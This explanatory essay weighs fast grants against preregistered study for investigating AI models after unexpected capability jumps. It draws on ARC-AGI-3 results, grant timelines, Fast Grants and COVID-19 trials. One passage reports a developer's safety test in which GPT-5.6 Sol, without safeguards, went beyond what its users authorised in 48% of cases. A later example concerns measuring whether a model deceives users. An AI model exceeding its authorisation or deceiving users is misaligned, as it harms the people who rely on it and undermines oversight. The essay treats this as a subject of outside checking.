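# Fast research funding for urgent AI safety investigations after unexpected jumps in capability

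## Capability jumps and the time a research grant takes

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes release a model that is much more capable than forecasters, or the companies themselves, expected. Outside researchers may then want to investigate within days, for instance to check the developer's safety claims before most users have the model. Many of them depend on research grants, which funders usually take months to award. Fast research funding aims to shorten that wait, mainly through fast grants, which funders decide on within days or a few weeks, usually from a short application. No published trial compares funding speeds in AI safety, so much of the evidence on whether fast grants work comes from emergency science during the COVID-19 pandemic.

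A capability jump is a rise in what AI models can do that is clearly larger, or comes clearly earlier, than forecasters or developers expected. A steep rise that everyone predicted is not a jump, though a smaller one that nobody predicted may be. Benjamin Todd (2026) gives an example in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026, which was 62 points above the end-of-year forecast and more than three years ahead of schedule.

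### A worked example: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out by trial how each game works and what its goal is. People can solve every game, but the best AI models scored under 1% at launch. *ARC Prize 2026* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one.

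ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the same model, says the foundation thought before the launch that efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because even a model that solved a game would need far more moves than a person. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The foundation described its expectation only after the result was in, so it is weaker evidence of surprise than a forecast dated before it. Still, the rise looks like a capability jump on any reasonable reading, though it is harder to say how much of it comes from the model.

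One complication is the software around the model, which AI researchers call a harness. It determines what the model can see and what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

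OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a uniform setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both sides have a point, because ARC Prize's setup shows how models compare under equal conditions, while OpenAI's shows what a model can do with the software its maker designed for it. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of result.

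Other testers have found gaps at least as large. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of the software project's own harness with Anthropic's Opus 5, which predates GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
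| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

If an older model can reach 99.95% with the right software, then a score near 100% is weak evidence of how much better the newest model is. The launch publicity for GPT-6 Astra made this easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave the 99.9% figure, and ARC Prize published both that figure and the score on the standard setup the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. Compared with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official test, 99.9% looks like a rise of 92 points. On the standard setup the rise was 55 points, and the other 37 came from the software. A 55-point rise is still a very large change between two models from one company within a few months.

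Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on how many moves a model takes compared with people. At launch, the formula squared the ratio of human moves to model moves. If the human baseline for a level was 10 moves, a model that finished in 100 scored (10/100)² = 1% for that level. A model would quadruple its score by solving the same levels in half the moves. The scores under 1% in March therefore do not show that models finished fewer than 1% of the levels. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

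Even the standard setup changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when Opus 4.8 took the lead with 1.5%, the foundation reworded the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It seems unlikely that the new wording explains much of the rise to 70.3%, but an outside investigator would want to check by running the old prompt on the new model. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so one run could use up an entire micro-grant (a fast grant of a few hundred to about twenty thousand dollars).

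### How often forecasters are surprised

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all of them had been too slow. This wider record matters because one striking benchmark would not justify a new way of funding research. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three hours; models reached that level in April. The widest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one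 of them, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

Todd's tally calls for some caution, because Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 and chose which forecasts to score. But the tally includes Todd's own errors, as well as predictions that forecasters got right. Most, for example, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

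Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts from 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI and inclined to expect fast progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, they expected 88%, but models reached only 80.9%. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, lower than what this group correctly expected for a year earlier. The same result can therefore be a jump relative to one forecast and on schedule relative to another, so a funder who wants to release money when a jump occurs would have to name in advance whose forecast counts.

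Two of the group's misses were on subjects that safety researchers would most want to investigate quickly. Models scored 82% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, while the median forecast was 62%. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. But two cases are weak evidence that dangerous abilities surprise people more than other abilities do, and events with a 30% chance are not rare.

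### The stages of an ordinary grant

An ordinary grant begins with a call for applications, in which the funder announces a subject, a budget and a deadline. Researchers apply, outside reviewers rate the applications, and a panel chooses which to fund. The funder and the researcher's institution then sign a contract, and the money arrives some time later.

The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is a recent example from AI safety. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute launched it in July 2025 and named the first 60 grantees five to eight months later, in early 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted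 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with staff on their plans and budgets and submitted full proposals. Expert reviewers and then a moderation board judged these proposals.

Applicants waited less than the whole interval for an answer, because the interval includes the weeks when the call was open. But researchers cannot apply between calls. The institute planned to open its next round in the summer of 2026, so someone who wanted to study a surprising model that March would have waited months to submit a proposal.

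A smaller scheme at the same institute shows how the time divides among the stages. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page sets these targets:

- two to four weeks to shortlist a first, brief application
- typically two weeks to complete a full application with the help of institute staff
- up to four weeks for the decision
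- a first meeting within two weeks of signing the contract
- payment monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on agreed milestones

Under this plan, the decision takes up to ten weeks. If the project starts at the first meeting and the first payment follows a month later, the money arrives about sixteen weeks after the first application, plus the time needed to sign the contract. The institute will consider making one payment in advance in exceptional cases. Otherwise a group has to cover its own salaries and computing costs for the first month, which is usually possible for a university but often not for an independent researcher.

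Much research suffers no harm from the time a grant takes. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are studying whether a different training method makes the resulting model's behaviour easier to predict. That question will be just as worth studying in six months, and the staff's help with the plan may well improve the work.

Questions about a particular model go out of date sooner. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said paying ChatGPT users would get the model over the coming days. It also reported results from its own safety test, which measured whether a model facing a very hard task goes beyond what its users authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. If an outside group had applied to the Challenge Fund that day for money to check this claim, a funding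 decision ten weeks later would have come in mid-November, just as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Findings about GPT-6 Astra might not have applied to the new version. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version extremely able at hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted.

### Three durations

Arguments about research speed often conflate three periods: the funder's decision, the study itself, and publication and checking. A fast grant shortens only the first. If the decision takes ten weeks, the study eight, and review and publication twelve, the result appears after thirty weeks, not counting time for contracts and payment. A funder who decides in three days reduces the total to a little over twenty weeks, but the result is still months away. Whether that reduction matters depends partly on whether anyone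 can responsibly use the findings before publication.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the durations can differ. ARC Prize published its scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch, presumably with earlier access to the model. This was possible because the games, the software and the human baseline already existed. Working out what the scores meant took longer. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* reports that, around the time of the test's launch, a custom harness from Duke University had raised a Claude model's score on one game from 0.25% to 97.1%. ARC Prize replied that the input format was not what held models back. OpenAI's account of the discarded reasoning followed at the end of July, and ARC Prize published its two-setup results for GPT-6 Astra in September, nearly six months after the launch.

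An exploratory study looks for effects worth testing. OpenAI's staff did this when they read through GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games, noticed the missing reasoning and tried other settings. A confirmatory study tests one effect that the researchers have stated in advance. To check the improvement this way, they would first fix the settings, the games and the size of improvement that counts as success, then run the test on games they hadn't used to choose the settings.

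To preregister a study, researchers post a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they see the data, so readers can tell which analyses were planned in advance. For a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and accepts the paper in principle before the researchers collect any data, so the decision to publish cannot depend on the results. This review delays the study, which is a problem when the model being studied may be out of date within months.

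People who want quicker answers after a capability jump disagree about which of these delays to reduce and what to give up in exchange. Some think funders should make small grants within days and accept that some of the money will produce nothing. Others think researchers should preregister their studies even in a hurry, because a fast wrong answer about a dangerous ability can mislead the people who act on it. A third group thinks any grant made after the jump comes late, so funders should pay in advance to have staff, model access agreements, and research protocols ready.

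## The case for small grants decided within days

Supporters of small, fast grants point out that findings about an AI model lose value quickly, because companies replace the model and people decide how to use and restrict it whether or not outside researchers have finished. Supporters also think that a researcher often needs only a modest sum to begin, and that a funder can afford many failed grants if a few succeed.

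### How a finding loses value

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company replaces a model 120 days after releasing it, and that a study of the model takes 21 days. If a researcher applies on the day of release and the funder decides in 5 days, the result is ready on day 26 and stays useful for 94 days. If the funder takes 200 days, the company has replaced the model before the study begins. The calculation is:

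useful days = lifetime of the model − decision time − length of the study

A negative result counts as zero. The table below repeats the calculation for a model that lasts 75 days, roughly the gap between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Decision time | Useful days, 120-day model | Useful days, 75-day model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 94 | 49 |
| 14 days | 85 | 40 |
| 70 days (the Challenge Fund's target) | 29 | 0 |
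| 200 days | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, the case for deciding within weeks is stronger than the case for deciding within days. Cutting the decision time from 70 days to 14 adds 56 useful days for the longer-lived model, while cutting it further to 5 adds only 9.

The illustration overstates the value of fast grants in some ways, because it leaves out the time for payment and publication. It also assumes that a finding becomes worthless once a new model appears. But a finding is still useful if the next version inherits the flaw, and it can lose value sooner if the important decision comes early. For example, a grant made after OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra could not have informed that release, but it could still have informed later safeguards or the release of the next version.

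### Small sums and rare successes

Many studies of a new model cost little. A researcher who already has a salary and the right skills may need only the money to run the model a few thousand times. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes 77 such small grants in *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. They averaged about $650, and most paid for computing or model access. Few people would spend weeks applying for $650, so many of these studies would probably never start under an ordinary grant scheme.

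Most small grants achieve little, and supporters accept this because they expect a few projects to produce most of the value. Some evidence from outside AI supports this pattern. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for more experimental research funding, cites an analysis of a programme of small, fast grants at the US National Science Foundation. One grant in ten led to what the analysis counted as transformative results.

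At a success rate of one in ten, a funder making $25,000 grants would spend $250,000 per major success. If careful review doubled that rate to one in five, the cost would fall to $125,000, but only for work still worth doing after the review. A quick decision can therefore be the better choice even when it is less accurate.

The size of a grant may also affect how much researchers hurry. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) presented a representative sample of academic researchers with a hypothetical grant whose terms varied randomly. Larger and longer grants reduced the researchers' focus on speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for money. A funder who wants an answer before the next model appears may welcome some haste, but a researcher hurrying towards the next grant may skip important checks.

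### Fast Grants

The best-known attempt to fund research this quickly is Fast Grants, a programme for COVID-19 science that opened on 7 April 2020. According to Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*, it began that March with a call between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. Researchers were waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to COVID-19. Collison and Cowen founded the programme with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and the three described it in a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021).

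Fast Grants launched about ten days after its founders had the idea, using the staff and systems of an existing grant programme at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* names the wartime National Defense Research Committee as its model. The committee could review a project within a week, and its director could authorise the work the next day.

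Applicants to Fast Grants had to lead a research group at an academic institution and already be working on a project that could help against Covid-19 within six months. The form took less than half an hour. Awards ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, and the fund promised a decision within 48 hours. Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020), Cowen's launch announcement, gave the available funding as just over $10 million. The founders eventually raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants.

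They had expected a few hundred applications at most but received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in all, so they funded a little over 4% of them.

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, read the applications. At least three reviewed each funded project, but they did not have to agree. The fund looked for projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. This suits a funder hoping for rare successes, because proposals that divide opinion tend to lose when scores are averaged. If three reviewers give one project 10, 3 and 3 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6, the second has the higher average even though no reviewer is excited about it.

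The founders estimate in their essay that each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, or 400 to 800 hours in total. That is four to eight minutes for each of the 6,000 applications, so reviewers can't have read most of the rejected ones closely. The founders said they had tried to find promising projects quickly, without aiming for perfection or fairness. They doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, but they report no second review that would test this.

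The fund promised decisions within 48 hours only for its first call, which produced more than 130 grants. For the second, in July 2020, it allowed itself 14 days. By then many of the obvious projects were under way, and the remaining proposals needed closer reading. A fund that responds to a capability jump might well change in the same way, deciding quickly on the obvious checks and more slowly on everything else.

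Fast money helped less where something else was holding up the work. Fast Grants paid for a number of drug trials in the United States, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them. It also helped fund the TOGETHER trial of existing drugs, which did go ahead. An AI researcher who has money but no access to the model faces a similar delay, so deciding a grant in five days helps little if the developer then takes three months to arrange access.

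The average Fast Grants award was also about $190,000, nearly ten times the largest micro-grant, and the recipients already had laboratories. The program is therefore better evidence of how quickly a funder can choose projects than of what a few thousand dollars can buy.

### SalivaDirect

The founders' most prominent example is SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test from the Yale School of Public Health. Early in the pandemic, most tests required a trained worker to take a sample from deep in the nose with a special swab, and a laboratory then had to extract the virus's genetic material. Swabs and staff were both scarce. The Yale team used saliva instead and replaced the extraction with an enzyme and five minutes of heating at 95°C.

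*Scalable solutions for global health* (Wyllie, Choate and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital comparison in which the test agreed with a standard swab test for 94% of positive cases. The materials cost between $1.21 and $4.39 per test. More than 200 laboratories joined the network, and by May 2024 they had recorded over 6.5 million tests.

US regulators authorised SalivaDirect on 15 August 2020 (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *FDA issues EUA for NBA-funded COVID-19 saliva test*, 2020), 130 days after Fast Grants opened. According to the founders' essay, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. At that pace, an NIH application submitted the day Fast Grants opened would have received an answer in late October at the earliest, about ten weeks after the authorisation.

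It is harder to say how much of this the grant made possible. George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020) suggests that the test might not have existed without it, but the university houses the fund and has an interest in the claim. Precision Vaccinations' *NBA and Yale Co-Sponsored Coronavirus Test Scores FDA Authorization* lists several other funders. The National Basketball Association and its players' union together gave more than $500,000, which exceeds the largest possible Fast Grant.

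An early grant could still have mattered more than its size suggests if it let the team start before the larger sums arrived. The founders say the team could not get timely money from its own school, which is consistent with this. Settling the question would require the date of each payment and evidence of what the team would have done without the grant.

### What the recipients said

When the founders later asked recipients how much the grants had sped up their work, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant accelerated it by a few months. These figures are the main evidence that Fast Grants made a difference, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear.

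The essay gives neither the number of respondents nor the response rate. If, as a hypothetical example, 100 of 260 recipients replied, then 64 people said their work depended on the grant, and the true share among all recipients could be anywhere from 25% to 86%, depending on what the other 160 would have said.

The respondents were also judging a funder that might support them again, and they were guessing what would have happened without the grant. The two favourable answers made up 96% of replies, about what one would expect from grateful recipients whether or not the money was decisive.

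A comparison group would have helped most. The fund turned down more than 5,000 applications, some of which must have come close to succeeding. If the founders had asked the applicants who came close whether and when they did the work anyway, comparing them with the grant recipients would have given a much better estimate of the fund's effect.

Some outside evidence supports the recipients. In May 2020, Berkeley's press office reported that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many proposals since the pandemic began, so money was hard to find that spring even at a leading university. But the founders concede that most recipients might have raised the money eventually. They judge that the fund accelerated some quite important work by perhaps six months and did not change the vaccine timeline.

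This concession weakens the argument less in AI than in medicine. A treatment that arrives six months late can still save lives for years, but if a model lasts only 120 days, delaying a study of it by six months is nearly the same as cancelling the study.

Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many efforts to improve science rest on good intentions "without good evidence" that they have worked. He still welcomed the experimentation. The centre received a Fast Grant.

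In *Not so fast with fast funding*, Holmes and Rubin (2022) accept that Fast Grants succeeded as a response to the pandemic. They argue against making such funding the norm, because it would damage transparency and equity and probably wouldn't make science more creative or efficient. The fund's record gives some grounds for concern. Its reviewers gave no formal credit for prestige, yet a large share of the grants went to people at the top twenty institutions. The public list of recipients also includes Hsu, one of the founders.

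A fund that opened only after a capability jump would be closer to the emergency measure that Holmes and Rubin accept. But if jumps came several times a year, the fund would rarely close, and their objections would apply to it too.

### The argument in AI safety

In *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (June 2023), Oliver Habryka, who had spent more than five years making grants, made a similar argument about AI safety funding. His main complaint was uncertainty. Applicants can wait months for an answer, often without any news, and donors add to the delay when each waits to see whether another will pay. Meanwhile, an organisation can't plan properly, and small experiments become hard to justify given what they might teach.

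Funding delays add up when each experiment depends on the last. A researcher who needs three two-week experiments, with a separate grant for each, would finish in 222 days if every decision took 60 days, and in 84 days if every decision took 14. A single larger grant would avoid most of the waiting, but a funder may be reluctant to commit to the third experiment before seeing the results of the first.

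Lightspeed Grants had a budget of $5 million and an application form meant to take one or two hours. It aimed to answer most applicants within 60 days, and those who needed a faster answer could ask for one within 14. For these urgent cases, selected evaluators could approve a grant immediately on their own judgement. The organisers would later assess how valuable each grant had been and raise or lower that evaluator's budget to match. Part of the scrutiny therefore happens after the decision and need not delay the work. Evaluators also have a reason to choose carefully, provided that the organisers can recognise a good grant afterwards.

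EA Funds, which makes grants from pooled donations, launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 with about $1 million. Its grants usually range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, so most are larger than micro-grants. EA Funds argues in its launch post that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. If the money comes late, some projects may never happen because the people behind them take a secure job or a PhD place instead. The fund accepts applications at any time, partly in the hope of finding projects that nobody had thought to ask for. It expects most grants to achieve little or nothing.

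Much of the case for fast grants concerns new organisations. Founders need an answer before their savings run out, while people testing a surprising model need one before the company replaces it. A fund built for founders might therefore choose the wrong people for a three-week test. At its launch, the fund deliberately promised no response times, preferring to publish figures once it was confident in them.

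### Whether delay costs as much in AI

During the pandemic, the need for speed was obvious. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* accepted that careful review has its place, but pointed to the heavy toll of each day of COVID-19. The founders of Fast Grants also justified their speed by the thousands of Americans dying daily, and did not recommend 48-hour decisions in all circumstances. A newly released AI model usually takes no such toll, so a sceptic can reasonably ask why studying it can't wait for ordinary review.

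The daily death toll was never quite the price of delay, though. Most research, however fast, would have saved nobody that day. A better estimate of what a day's delay costs is:

cost of a day's delay = harm per day × chance that the finding changes what people do × share of the harm that the change prevents

Funders in 2020 knew the harm per day fairly well and had to guess the rest, but AI funders have to guess everything, including the harm per day. This makes the case for speed less certain, but it doesn't show that delay does little harm. If a model gives useful help to people attacking computer systems, for example, the harm can begin on the day of release, long before anyone has measured it.

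Some funders also think time is short for the field as a whole. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that the organisation, a large funder of AI safety, is trying to make grants faster partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. This is a good reason to avoid wasting months, but a weaker reason to decide in two days rather than fourteen, because twelve days matter little over several years unless a particular decision falls within those twelve days.

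The case for deciding within days is strongest when someone is about to act and would act differently after seeing the result. For example, a developer may be choosing safeguards for a wider release, or a government may be deciding whether to let its staff use the model. A funder could ask on the application form who will use the finding and by what date. If an applicant can't name anyone, the project may still be excellent, but it can probably wait for an ordinary grant.

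## The case for preregistered study

Supporters of preregistration worry that hurried researchers will search the data until they find a pattern, then report it as though they had planned to test for it. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice can look reasonable to the person making it even if the final result is due to chance.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs a single test for an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so:

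chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the researcher reports all 20 tests, readers can correct for the number of tests. They might require each test to meet a threshold of 0.25% (5% divided by 20), which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. But if the researcher reports only the test that succeeded, readers don't know that a correction is needed.

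Researchers who study AI models face many such choices. Suppose an outside group wants to know whether a new model deceives its users more often than the previous one. The group has to decide how to word the prompts, which tools to give the model, how many answers to sample per question, and who or what grades the answers. Four wordings, three sets of tools, two sampling settings and two graders make 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of the experiment. If the versions were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 91%. The versions overlap heavily, so the true figure is between 5% and 91% and is hard to estimate.

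The group can have this problem without running all 48 versions. If it tries one, finds nothing, decides that the grader was too strict and tries another, the data have already influenced the method. Changing the method can also affect the result far more than chance variation does. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score by changing two settings.

This flexibility is harmless for some questions. To find out whether a model can break into a particular computer system at all, a researcher should try as many prompts as possible, because one success that others can check is enough to show that it can. Flexibility becomes a problem when the question is how often the model succeeds, or whether it does better than its predecessor. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving any task on a 100-task test. A single run will usually score within about 5 points of 50%, but the best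 of 20 runs will average about 59%. A researcher who tries 20 prompts on the new model and one on the old could easily report a nine-point improvement where none exists.

### Evidence that registration changes results

In 2000, the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which medical researchers declare a trial's main outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

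Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to pick their main outcome at the end, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same rate as before 2000.

This evidence is suggestive, but it compares two periods, and other things also changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos hardly changed, which rules out one rival explanation. They had more trouble ruling out the possibility that fewer effective heart drugs were left to discover. Ordinary care had probably improved too, which would leave a new drug less room to help.

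Most of the later trials were also not preregistered in the strict sense. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, so the researchers can only have used the new registry after the work had begun. The comparison therefore supports declaring a main outcome before publication more strongly than declaring it before collecting any data.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports from the same period. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers, but in only 44% of 71 registered reports.

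It is unclear how much of this gap comes from fixing the analysis in advance. Registered reports also remove the bias towards publishing successes, because the journal accepts the paper before there are any results, and researchers may choose the format for their more doubtful hypotheses. But these other effects would have to be quite strong to explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points.

The bias towards publishing successes is a separate problem for fast grants. A researcher who spends $650 testing a new model and finds nothing unusual has little reason to write it up. If 20 small groups test the same model and only the one with an alarming result publishes, readers face the 64% problem even though each group ran just one test.

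### What critics of preregistration argue

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues reject two claims made for preregistration. The strong claim is that it solves statistical problems such as the one with 20 tests, and the weak claim is that it prompts people to think harder about their theories and methods. The critics argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the match between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If the match is poor, a better procedure adds little, and writing a plan doesn't improve the theory.

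An AI safety group might preregister a test of whether a model is deceptive and measure deception by counting false statements. A model that was merely mistaken would then count as deceptive, even if the group followed its plan carefully.

Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, argue that preregistration shows readers which analyses researchers planned and reduces flexibility that researchers may not notice. They accept that planning an analysis before seeing data takes practice, and that reporting departures from the plan takes judgement. Nosek's Center for Open Science runs a registry for such plans, so it has a stake in the debate.

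The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Preregistration can't fix a badly chosen measure, but even when the measure is good, readers still need to know how many analyses the researcher tried. *Preregistration of a forking path*, a post from the Psychonomic Society, asks whether a preregistered finding deserves more weight than an otherwise identical one. Arguably it wouldn't if readers knew about every analysis the researcher had run or considered. They rarely do, and they are least likely to know this about a result posted a few days after a model's release.

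A more practical objection is that preregistration takes time. In teaching slides, Lakens (2025) cites a survey of 288 researchers in which 62% had preregistered a study. They named better planning and transparency as the main benefits and time as the main barrier. Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, summarized their results as "better science but more work".

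How much the delay matters depends on the kind of preregistration. For the 120-day model, a grant decision in 5 days left 94 useful days. If the researcher spends two extra days writing and posting a time-stamped plan, 92 remain. If a journal takes 60 days to review the plan for a registered report, 34 remain, and none remain for a model that lasts 75 days. The delay is therefore a weak reason to skip a time-stamped plan, but a strong reason not to insist on a registered report unless the journal can review it much faster.

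### Small trials during COVID-19

In March 2020, Didier Raoult's group in Marseille reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the coronavirus from most treated patients within six days. The group had not assigned treatment at random, and its analysis of 36 patients left out six other treated patients, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

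Doctors had already used the drug widely without good evidence that it worked. Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* that almost half of hospital patients with COVID-19 in one US dataset received it in March 2020, as did about 85% in Spain. US use fell to about 7% in May, when the World Health Organization paused its own test of the drug over safety concerns. The large RECOVERY trial later found that the drug didn't work. One paper can't account for all of this use, because doctors had few alternatives and were treating very sick people.

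The enthusiasm also took up research capacity. According to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers had planned, started or finished 689 trials by 9 April 2020, of which 110 tested hydroxychloroquine alone. The median enrollment target was only 120 participants. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, if 10% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 2,005 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug cuts deaths by a quarter.

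Running many small trials of one drug also recreates the problem of multiple tests. At the usual threshold, a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the drug's favour. If the drug were useless and all 110 trials had finished, there would have been a 94% chance of at least one such result, and the expected number would have been nearly three. Preregistering each trial doesn't change these numbers, but a public registry lets readers see that a lone success is one of 110 attempts.

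In 2020, the trade publication Pink Sheet quoted Janet Woodcock, then a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, as estimating that only about 6% of the arms in these trials (groups of patients who receive the same treatment) would yield data that anyone could act on. By early 2021, PharmTech (2021) was reporting that 5% of whole trials were both randomised and large enough. Woodcock (2021), in *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress*, also complained that many small trials had studied similar treatments in similar patients.

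A more detailed assessment gave a less bleak figure. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. They judged 194 on all three criteria (design, recruitment and whether the trial repeated an earlier one) and found 30% informative. The difference from Woodcock's estimate is probably partly due to how each treated trial size. Hutchinson and colleagues checked whether a trial was recruiting as planned, but not whether the planned number was large enough. Since 85% of their trials were randomised, small size was probably a more common fault than lack of randomisation.

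These figures support preregistration less well than they might seem to. All 500 trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov with a declared main outcome, yet most still fell short. Many lacked someone with the power to say that the trial was too small to be worth starting. A journal does this when it reviews a registered report, and a funder can do it too.

Hutchinson and colleagues' own paper shows how registration can help. Under the definition of a redundant trial that they had set in advance, 4.1% of trials were potentially redundant. Under a broader definition that they added later, which ignored differences in the outcome and the comparison group, 82% of trials resembled an earlier one. Publishing only one of these figures could have given readers nearly the opposite impression of pandemic research from publishing only the other. They published both and labelled the second as a later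 addition.

Some researchers defend small trials because others can combine their results. *Much ado about something* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2021) replies to one such defence by Atle Fretheim, who had asked whether some trial evidence wasn't better than none. Combining trials works best when they measure the same thing, and often they didn't. Hutchinson and colleagues found 63 trials that differed from another trial only in their main outcome. Small groups testing an AI model could avoid this problem fairly easily by agreeing to use the same prompts and grader before they start.

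### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

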